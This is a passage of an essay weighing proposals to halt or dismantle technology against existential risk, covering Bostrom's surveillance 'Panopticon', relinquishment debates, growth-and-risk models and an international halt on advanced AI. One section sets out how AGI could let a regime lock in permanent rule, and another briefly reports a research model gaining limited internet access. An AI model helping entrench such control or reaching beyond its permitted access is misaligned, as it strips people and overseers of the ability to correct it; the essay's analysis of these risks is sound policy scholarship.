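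Kaczynski's own theory implies that his remedy would not last. If selection favours groups that seize an immediate advantage, it would favour the first group to rebuild its foundries after industrial society had fallen. That group would defeat communities that refused to make steel, just as the king who fells his trees defeats the king who spares them. Kaczynski can reply that nobody could rebuild for centuries, but that only postpones the problem.

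Schmookler thinks foragers escaped the struggle for power because nature limited how far their societies could grow. Even if a return to foraging ended the struggle, as a primitivist might hope, it could resume once people somewhere took up farming again. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it could begin again.

Schmookler writes that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them, and not only through the struggle for power. This makes a halt even harder to maintain, because even people with no enemies would have reasons to break it, such as getting penicillin for a child dying of an infection.

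### What enforcement would take

Bostrom describes the most detailed system of enforcement, intended as a remedy for a vulnerable world. Preventive policing would stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, even if no punishment could deter them. Global governance would stop states from doing the same, and would make reluctant ones police their citizens. He compares a country that refused to do this, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

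He illustrates such policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI programs classify the wearer's activity and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the recording and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

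Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the price might soon fall to $140. He expects the system to save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. He does not recommend building it, and says he leaves out almost all the arguments against it.

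The Panopticon is meant to prevent acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city. A general halt would be harder to enforce because it would forbid things that most people want, including new medicines. The police would face far more offenders and could expect much less help from the public.

Banning ordinary materials might involve measures like those in Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear weapons. To enforce a ban on glass and batteries, governments in the story punish possession harshly, perhaps by execution on the spot, pay informers large rewards, and frequently raid homes. People might put up with this because they have seen cities destroyed. But a successful halt would prevent the disaster that could have shown people why they needed it, and after 500 years without one, many would reasonably ask whether there had ever been any danger.

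States have also been slow to accept much smaller restrictions. Bostrom notes that the superpowers could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up most of their nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. He points out that global governance could also arise without agreement if one superpower became strong enough to impose it. That would prevent defection by creating something very close to a world dictatorship.

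Bostrom thinks the two parts of this system would together deal with most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology. If he is right, a government able to enforce a general halt would hardly need one, because it could let people invent things and stop them from using the dangerous ones. An advocate can reply that no police force could prevent a disaster that nobody foresees, such as one caused by a physics experiment with a hidden danger. But this supports a ban on certain experiments much better than it supports a general halt that also covers ordinary technology such as tractors.

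### Who keeps the machines?

A world that had dismantled its industry could not run the High-tech Panopticon, which needs computer chips, power stations and a communications network. These in turn need mines, refineries and trained engineers. If the enforcers kept all of this while everyone else farmed, they would be a small industrial state ruling a large agricultural one, and the farmers could not remove them by force.

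Enforcers without advanced technology would be much less frightening but much less effective. Police on horseback could find a steelworks, because furnaces and mines are hard to hide, but they could not defeat an army it had equipped. They might not even hear of a steelworks on another continent until ships built with its steel arrived.

Bostrom faces a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A world authority could order states to dismantle them all, with thorough inspections of every state, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody tried to build new ones. The second option protects better against cheating, but it leaves the most dangerous weapons with the one organisation nobody can resist.

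Giving the police a monopoly would end races between countries, which would let the police be more careful. But Kaczynski's warning that a victorious power tends to split into factions applies here too, and each faction would have a reason to develop better weapons. The police would also want to stay ahead of smugglers. In either case, technology would continue to develop in secret, under the control of very few people.

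A freeze largely avoids the paradox, since everybody would keep their existing machines and the police would need no technology that ordinary people lacked. Bostrom thinks states could already counter much of the threat from individuals by making full use of today's surveillance technology. But a forbidden discovery may need only a small laboratory or a computer. Both would be widespread in a frozen world, so the police would have to watch people's work very closely.

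### Taboo, religion and isolation

Perhaps people could give up technology voluntarily, without any police. The most famous supposed example is Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. He thought this proved that people could live well, and in a civilised way, without economic growth. In a review titled *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) could not see how it proved that.

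The story is largely false. Enomoto (2018) reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account for lack of evidence. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. But the order's second article mentioned only swords, and its main purpose was to separate warriors from villagers. Villagers kept many of their guns. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number they held rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, the number held by 955 households rose from 436 in 1745 to 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.

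The villagers did give up shooting each other for a long time. According to Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, they treated guns as farm tools for frightening or killing animals that damaged crops. In the 1840s, people grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups, and began to treat guns as weapons again. A custom can evidently restrain how people use a widespread technology for generations. But this one lasted only as long as people felt safe, and a halt would have to survive wars and famines.

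Japan's rulers also kept most foreigners out, which protected the country until 1853, when American steamships arrived and the government had no good way to resist them. Within a few decades Japan had built a modern army, navy and industry, much like the tribe that survives by imitation.

Ming China's decision to end its long-distance voyages shows how little one country's restraint limits others, even when that country is the largest in the world. Between 1405 and 1433, the court sent out seven great fleets under the admiral Zheng He, some of them as far as East Africa. It had also banned private overseas trade in 1371, but the ban encouraged smuggling and piracy, and the court relaxed it in 1567. By then Portuguese ships had been coming to the Chinese coast for about fifty years. The court ended the voyages because of cost and court politics, so the case does not test whether fear of disaster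 can sustain a halt.

The Amish are a better model of giving up technology without a dictator. About 400,000 of them live in North America, and each church district decides for itself which technologies to allow. Most refuse to own cars or take electricity from the public grid. Young adults choose whether to be baptised into the church, and roughly 85 per cent of those who grow up Amish do so.

But the Amish depend on the society around them. They are pacifists whom the American government protects, and they use hospitals and buy factory-made goods. They also let people leave. If 15 per cent of each generation wanted to leave a worldwide Amish society of 500 million, 75 million people would want machines and have nowhere else to get them. The society would have to let them build the machines or stop them by force.

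### How technology could make a regime permanent

An advocate of halting can answer that technology may itself lead to a permanent dictatorship. The main danger is lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change. Rulers have always wanted this, but totalitarian states usually fall because of war, resistance or failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk.

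Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can, might remove all three. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a dominant government could use it to enforce a constitution indefinitely. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The government first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then builds soldiers and police that obey the constitution and consult this AGI whenever the meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all, and regularly reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to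 the Supreme Court.

MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely, or train an AI to imitate them closely. With such an AI, Stalin could have filled the army and the police with copies of himself. Rulers might also design their subjects' preferences so that nobody would want to rebel, which would make surveillance unnecessary.

A regime would not need all these powers from the start. Suppose it can stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, uses those to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each extension has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the regime has a 53 per cent chance of completing the six extensions it needs to last 1,270 years. If it had to renew its power every 10 years at the same odds, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 600,000.

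A world dictatorship might arise without conquest. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a working note from Forethought, suggests that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If so, continuing to develop technology also risks a world dictatorship, and an advocate of a halt can fairly ask which course carries the greater risk.

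Low technology would limit how far a tyrant could reach. The Mongol Empire, the largest land empire in history, began to break up about thirty years after Genghis Khan died. But low technology may not limit how long oppression lasts. One reader of a blog post on totalitarianism pointed to ancient Egypt, where pharaohs ruled, with interruptions, for about 3,000 years. Slavery lasted longer still. A world of many farming societies would probably contain some terrible governments, but people could sometimes escape them, and the good societies would survive as examples.

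This is a strong reason to stop AI from being built in a way that lets a few people control everyone else. It is a much weaker reason for a general halt, because the benefit comes from having many independent societies. A halt enforced by a single world authority would give up that independence.

### A halt is also a lock-in

A permanent halt would itself decide the future for later generations. If 500 million people then farmed for a million years, about 1,700 people would live under the decision for every person alive when it was made. They would have had no say in it. Extinction would also leave later generations no say, but a halt would bind them even if catastrophe had never been coming.

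*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* illustrates what a permanent halt could forgo with an urn that contains one black ball and its antidote. Drawing both gives an even chance of extinction or of a safe civilisation that outlasts the Earth. If people draw neither, they live until some natural disaster kills them. Even if technology improved nobody's life, drawing both would have the higher expected value as long as the safe civilisation lasted more than twice as long as the halted one. With only a 5 per cent chance of success, it would have to last more than 20 times as long. The paper assumes that a mature civilisation would be safe, which advocates of halting doubt.

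The greater worry is that the enforcer could become a permanent dictatorship. Totalitarian rule has so far been fairly brief. In a draft chapter quoted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China both became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He attributed this to the trouble totalitarian states have with succession. They fall behind their rivals unless they let future leaders learn from the outside world, but leaders who see the outside world may stop believing in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind.

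Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that made succession easier. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He was especially afraid that people would create such a government because of exaggerated fears of doomsday. By Caplan's reasoning, a freeze before AGI and life extension would offer some protection, because its rulers would still be mortal.

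*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that states, left unchecked, have been more dangerous than inventions. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people. A surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would look for dissenters as well as weapons. According to the essay, at least 15 per cent of people might strongly resist, and killing them all would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. A world state would also have no competitors to correct its mistakes, so if it banned research that would have led to an antidote, nobody else could do that research.

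Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a sufficiently bad ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape its policies by moving abroad. A halt would also remove the hope that some invention might weaken the regime.

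Advocates of a halt argue that small risks from technology add up over many centuries, but the same is true of risks from the enforcer. Suppose that each century there is a 1 per cent chance of a tyrant taking permanent control of it. The chance of avoiding this for a million years would be practically zero. For a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about one in 14,000 per century. An advocate might answer that good institutions would reduce the risk over time. That may be right, but Ord has the same hope for technological civilisation.

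Careful design could make tyranny less likely. Bostrom suggests dividing control of a surveillance system among several independent groups, who must all agree before anyone can use it, and showing officials only the information they need. A federation with divided powers might also be safer than a single executive. One reader of Caplan's draft thought that a planned world government would be hard to corrupt, because a would-be despot could not point to a foreign enemy. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Both arguments have some merit, but many constitutions have failed within decades, and none has been tested for even a thousand years.

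AI might allow enforcement without a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it, provided that each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do. Such a treaty could in principle last indefinitely. But people would have to build AGI first, so the treaty could not protect them from the dangers of doing so.

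### Keeping options open

It seems better to halt technology until we know more, because people can restart it after a pause but cannot undo extinction. This argument has real force only if people can in fact lift the halt.

Let s be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if people carry on now, and s2 the chance if they wait first and use the time well. Let k be the chance that the halt can never be lifted, perhaps because its enforcers refuse to go. If we ignore the value of a halted future and the cost of delay, waiting is better when

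(1 − k) × s2 > s.

This condition is the same as the one for a second attempt after a collapse, except that the chance of lifting the halt replaces the chance of recovery.

| Chance of success now | Chance after waiting | Waiting is better if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 6% |
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |

Pessimists have much more to gain from waiting. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 per cent likely should accept an even chance of getting stuck if the wait would double humanity's chance of success. But a wait that doesn't improve that chance only postpones the disaster.

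Keeping options open is never a reason to prefer a permanent halt to a temporary one, because a permanent halt sets k at 100 per cent. An advocate of a permanent halt has to make the bold claim that no amount of learning, even over the next million years, would make technology safe enough, and that people can already know this.

Temporary halts tend to become permanent if they require strong enforcement. MacAskill's calculation of how regimes extend their power applies equally to an emergency government, and universal surveillance would make extending its power much easier. A ten-year pause that needs a High-tech Panopticon could therefore have a higher k than a hundred-year pause that countries maintain by ordinary inspections.

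Bostrom warns that people may wait too long to prepare. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but somebody might work out how to misuse a dangerous laboratory result within days of its publication. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. This would make it possible to act quickly, but it would also allow any future tyrant to switch the system on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Whether that is likely depends on how often governments give up emergency powers they no longer need.

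Someone would also have to decide when to end the halt. The enforcers would know most about the remaining dangers, but they would lose their power when it ended. One safeguard would be to have the halt lapse on a fixed date unless most countries voted to renew it. This would stop the enforcers from prolonging the halt by doing nothing, but the countries that most wanted to resume could simply wait for it to lapse, even if the danger had not passed.

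## Would a narrower halt do the same work?

Banning one kind of laboratory requires much less government power than banning invention, and citizens give up much less. According to premise (4), no such less drastic measure would do as well as a halt. Advocates of a general halt therefore have to show that humanity could not protect itself by giving up a few dangerous technologies, by developing defences before weapons, or by stopping only advanced AI. Advocates of dismantling also have to show that a freeze would fail.

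### Giving up the most dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known proposal of this kind in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired in April 2000. He feared genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms) because their products might copy themselves. A nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, but anyone could copy the idea for a self-copying germ or machine, which would then spread without further help.

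Joy considered and rejected other remedies. He thought people who fled into space might take their problems with them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed releasing tiny machines to act as an immune system against dangerous ones, but Joy replied that these defenders could attack living things, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He concluded that "the only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge as well as some kinds of machine.

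He admitted that this would be hard to police, because inspectors struggle most when forbidden work looks like legitimate work. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories, but companies worldwide would pursue genetics and robotics for profit. Inspection would therefore have to be on "an unprecedented scale", and scientists would have to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

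Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and had helped to alert him to them, but thought it impossible to ban whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, results from a trend towards smaller components in every industry, and thousands of unconnected projects contribute to it. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers might agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central computer. As he acknowledged, the second safeguard cannot work for living things, which carry their own instructions.

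Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. He thought they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good, because defences had kept up with them. This is weak evidence about engineered diseases. Programmers can study a new computer virus after it has done some damage and then protect everyone else, but that works only if the first attack is survivable and spreads more slowly than the remedy.

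The philosopher Max More raised a different objection to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping technologies that are easier to hide and far more useful. But more than eighty years after the first test, only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the danger grows with the number of people who have a weapon, slowing its spread helps a great deal, even if it falls well short of a halt.

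Bostrom calls general relinquishment "a non-starter" but thinks some limited bans make sense. His best example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could need less energy and a smaller plant. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make bombs easier to build in secret, so the world would be better off without it. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that biologists could get DNA without having their own machines to make it. Both measures give up little because each restricts a single step that a weapon-maker would find hard to avoid. Governments in Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear weapons had no such step to restrict, since the ingredients were in every house.

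### The ban on biological weapons

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. The United States did not wait for other countries, because these weapons take an enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention then opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that for more than twenty years the convention was the only treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

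The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg described 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, which was civilian only in name. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Russian officials acknowledged the programme for a few years under President Yeltsin, but Russia later denied it had ever existed, according to the FAS review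 of *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

The treaty had no inspectors and still has none. Compliance and verification are among the subjects before a working group of member states, according to CBW Events, which follows the negotiations. The group's ninth session was scheduled for August 2026, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The Soviet case shows that a state can hide dozens of weapons facilities when they look much like ordinary vaccine plants, and that a narrow halt on biological weapons could fail for years without anyone outside knowing. But because the treaty had no inspectors, we can't infer from it how well a ban with inspections would work.

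An advocate of dismantling can argue that if forbidden work is hard to find because it resembles legitimate work, a wider ban is easier to police. In a world without a pharmaceutical industry, any large fermentation tank would be evidence of a violation. But banning vaccines as well as weapons would give many more people a reason to break the ban. Almost every parent wants vaccines, whereas most governments had decided they could do without the weapon the Soviet government wanted.

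### Changing the order of inventions

The order in which people invent things matters, even if they will eventually invent everything they can. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, governments could pay for faster detection of disease outbreaks and better ways of finding secret weapons programmes, while researchers avoided work on biological weapons and any technique that would let one person alter the Earth's climate.

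Suppose a weapon arrives g years before an adequate defence, and that in each of those years there is a risk h of catastrophe. The chance of getting through is about

e^(−hg).

If h is 3 per cent, humanity has a 41 per cent chance of surviving a 30-year gap and a 74 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year gap. If the defence comes first, there is no gap. Delaying the weapon by 20 years does as much good as developing the defence 20 years sooner, and neither requires anyone to give up technology in general. A pause in all science, like the one-year pause Clancy modelled, would delay the weapon and the defence equally and leave the gap unchanged.

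It is often hard to speed up protective technologies without also speeding up dangerous ones. Faster DNA synthesis helps people design both vaccines and diseases. Researchers may also misjudge which discoveries are protective. Bostrom accepts that this makes it difficult to favour protective technologies, but thinks some choices are obvious.

The more serious problem is that an adequate defence may never come. In that case the gap never closes, and the chance of survival falls towards zero as the years pass. Delaying the weapon still gives people more years of safety but does not change the outcome. Bostrom acknowledges that differential development cannot solve this problem if destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is as advanced as it can be. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit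 in Berkeley, are pessimistic for a similar reason. They think some new technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

An attacker's advantage may not be decisive, because defenders usually have far more money and people. If a weapon did give attackers a decisive advantage, humanity would need to ban it permanently and police the ban strictly enough to make it work, but that would still be a narrow halt. An argument for a general halt would have to show that there are too many such weapons to ban separately, or that nobody can recognise them in time.

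### Stopping where we are

A freeze deals with both of those difficulties because it stops every new technology, so nobody has to predict which would be dangerous. It would prevent future transition risks, such as building the first superintelligent machine, but would make today's state risks, such as keeping nuclear arsenals, permanent.

Nuclear war is the obvious one. Biology is harder to judge. Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics this century allows for advances that a freeze would prevent, so the risk in a frozen world should be lower. But more and more people could learn the methods that already exist. Meanwhile, bacteria would go on evolving resistance to today's antibiotics, and nobody would be developing new ones. The result depends heavily on how dangerous present-day biology is:

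| State risk per century after a freeze | Average survival | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war only, 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 years | 90% |
| The same, plus 1 in 100 from biology | 9,000 years | 33% |
| The same, plus 1 in 30 from biology | 2,900 years | 3% |

In January 2024 H.F., a contributor to an online forum, asked why humanity could not accept life roughly as it was in 2010, without advanced AI or long lifespans, for the next 10,000 years or more. One reader replied that a civilisation held at that level would eventually collapse through climate change, war or exhausted resources. Another expected a nuclear war every couple of centuries. H.F. answered that people recover from collapses but not from extinction, and would have preferred the certainty of collapse to a more than 5 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Later that month H.F. added that permanently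 stopping technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

A freeze could include giving up some existing weapons. Joy argued that cutting the world's nuclear weapons to 100 would remove the extinction threat they pose, and thought this considerably easier than abolishing them. Governments could also restrict the riskiest work with pathogens. Advocates of dismantling technological civilisation therefore have to compare it with a freeze that includes such measures and still keeps hospitals and tractors.

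### Could growth be safer than stopping?

Some economists think that a freeze could make humanity less likely to survive than faster progress would. Thorstad's objections to an early version of their argument came up earlier. In the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

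S = exp(−∫ δ(A) dt) = exp(−∫ [δ(A)/Ȧ] dA),

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The second form adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. A society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so it runs half the risk there.

Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage, with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, before it is safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of getting through is 61 per cent. Moving through it twice as fast raises the chance to 78 per cent. If people stop halfway, the yearly risk continues indefinitely. If no safe stage lies ahead, catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed, so hurrying does not make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear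 standoffs again.

This model assumes that people can reach safety by advancing, so a second model tries to explain why they might. Society consumes a fraction x of what it could produce and gives up the rest for the sake of safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β,

where δ₀ is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce the danger. As in the early version, people give up more for safety as they grow richer, so the risk first rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving for ever only if extra consumption loses its value fairly fast, with Growiec and Prettner's θ above 1.

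In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of never suffering one. If technology froze today and the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would drop to 65 per cent after about 430 years and to 14 per cent after 2,000. Jumping ahead by ten years, by contrast, would raise the original 65 per cent by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the model is a much stronger argument against stopping than for hurrying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the illustration clear, so these figures are not a forecast.

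A primitivist can fairly object that surviving for ever is the wrong test. A society with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year will also die out eventually, but it lasts a million years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the risk at a low enough level of technology could be very small. Their argument therefore counts heavily against freezing technology at today's level but much less against dismantling it, provided that it stays dismantled.

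The case for growth also fails if faster growth does not speed up safety. Suppose technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while institutions and safety measures improve with time alone, so that the yearly risk is (1 + t)^k/(1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total risk is finite and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14 per cent, but if k is 1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Anyone who thinks that institutions and safety measures take time to improve, whatever the state of technology, therefore has a reason to favour slower growth.

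Transition risk can also reverse the result. If each new technology requires a dangerous experiment whose risk is the same whenever it happens, the speed of progress makes no difference to the total risk. Faster progress can increase the total if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence. If all risk came from such experiments, stopping altogether would be safest, because nobody would carry out the later ones.

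The two kinds of risk can also occur together. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, because without growth even a small state risk continues for ever. But the conclusion concerns technology as a whole, and people may be able to stop one dangerous experiment while other technology keeps advancing.

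The second model also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The Cold War supports this, since the superpowers' arsenals peaked only in 1986, when both countries were much richer than in 1945. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down would reduce the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. Kaczynski's theory of competition predicts such a failure, so using the model to refute him requires assuming that he is wrong about politics.

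### Halting only advanced AI

Most of the existential risk in Ord's estimate for this century comes from AI, and much of that is transition risk. This makes AI the best candidate for a narrow halt. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it. They could then respond to an emergency, pause development for months or years, and, if necessary, extend the pause to decades. The halt would not have to be permanent, because research would resume once developers had good evidence that they could continue safely.

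Verification would rely mainly on tracking computer chips. Training the most advanced systems takes many specialised chips, which are easy to count and hard to hide in large numbers, and only a few companies can make them. Governments could record where the chips are and monitor how they are used. If something looked wrong, they could examine the records or send inspectors. Such a halt would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, since producing a dangerous germ requires no comparable supply chain.

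Barnett and Scher acknowledge several weaknesses. Better algorithms could let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. If the number needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have to watch many ordinary buildings. Some chips are already untracked or sit in military facilities that no government wants foreigners to visit. More countries may learn to make their own. The same chips also run harmless programs, which may be hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. A long halt would therefore probably have to cover some research on algorithms too, which is much harder to monitor than hardware.

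Barnett and Scher consider reaching political agreement the greatest obstacle. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol as precedents, but admit that neither is very close, because AI is likely to be extremely useful until the point where people need to stop. If the United States had a large enough lead, it could halt alone at first and use the time to negotiate, but other countries would eventually catch up. An international halt would also carry some of the dangers of global enforcement, and Barnett and Scher rate its risk of a bad lock-in as medium.

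So far, the only halts have been brief and voluntary. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models.

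How long a halt should last depends on what people do with the time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. But delay also adds risk, because other dangers accumulate and a safe superintelligence could help to prevent them. Ord's estimates for all existential risks except AI total about 9 per cent a century, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. On these numbers, a year of delay removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. A 50-year halt would remove nearly all the risk from AI, but carry a 5 per cent chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime.

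After that, waiting would only add risk. McAleese stresses how uncertain his guesses are, but the comparison holds even if research is several times slower than he supposes. It fails if research makes no progress, because the halt would then have no natural end. Otherwise, people who expect AI to destroy humanity have a strong reason to stop AI for some decades, but no reason to give up other technologies such as penicillin.

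### When would only dismantling be enough?

Kaczynski thought narrow halts were hopeless because he saw modern technology as a single system whose bad parts cannot be removed. Kurzweil quotes this argument in his reply to Joy and agrees that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled. Progress in medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing. But some parts are easier to separate than others. Manufacturers stopped using chlorofluorocarbons and still make refrigerators, and power stations can run without laser isotope separation.

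Kaczynski's case is stronger if there are many separate dangers. If humanity needed 20 bans, and each had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them would hold is 36 per cent. Some dangers may also be unforeseen, and no government can ban an invention that it has not imagined. Ord puts the chance of an unforeseen disaster of human origin this century at one in thirty, the same as for engineered pandemics. Many separate or unforeseen dangers, together with weapons that have no lasting defence, would make a strong case against relying on narrow halts.

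But it would be a case for a freeze, which stops unforeseen inventions too. To justify dismantling, a primitivist also has to show that some existing technology is too dangerous to keep and too entangled with the rest of industry to give up separately. A country can give up nuclear weapons separately, by scrapping its warheads and keeping its power stations. Biology is harder to separate, because equipment that makes vaccines may also make weapons. If today's methods were enough to end humanity, and no defence were possible, a freeze would leave the danger in place permanently. Even then, people would have to give up only modern biology, not tractors or electric light, though the resulting disease would do terrible harm.

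The primitivist's best reply is that a freeze would not last. People with laboratories and factories would keep having new ideas, and some would try them out, while people who had lost their factories would need centuries to rebuild them. This is a real advantage of dismantling, and it would matter most to someone who thinks industry will always produce new dangers faster than people can control them, however much they spend on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this is the case where β is no greater than α. A society could then avoid catastrophe only by letting its consumption fall towards zero, which they describe as destroying civilisation by other means.

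A primitivist could accept that description and still prefer it to extinction. But judging by the record so far, people can reduce danger without becoming poorer. Since 1986, governments have cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 to about 12,000, while average incomes have roughly doubled.

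## May anyone impose a halt on everyone else?

Governments stop people from doing dangerous things all the time, and hardly anyone objects in principle. If most countries agreed after open debate to ban a technology, the ban would coerce its opponents, much as speed limits do. Such coercion can be acceptable because the people it binds had some say in it, courts and elections restrain those who enforce it, and later voters can repeal it. A halt that a small group forced on the world, whether a movement, a company or a single government, would have none of these features.

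Scientists have managed a small, legitimate halt. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as an example of how a group can avoid a mistake that is likely whenever each member can act alone.

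Legitimacy comes in degrees. Powerful countries could bully weaker ones into signing a treaty, and even if every country signed, nobody could consult the later generations whom a permanent halt would bind. These are reasons to want a fairer procedure, but even a flawed treaty is more legitimate than a halt that a small group imposes by force, without any procedure.

### The unilateralist's curse

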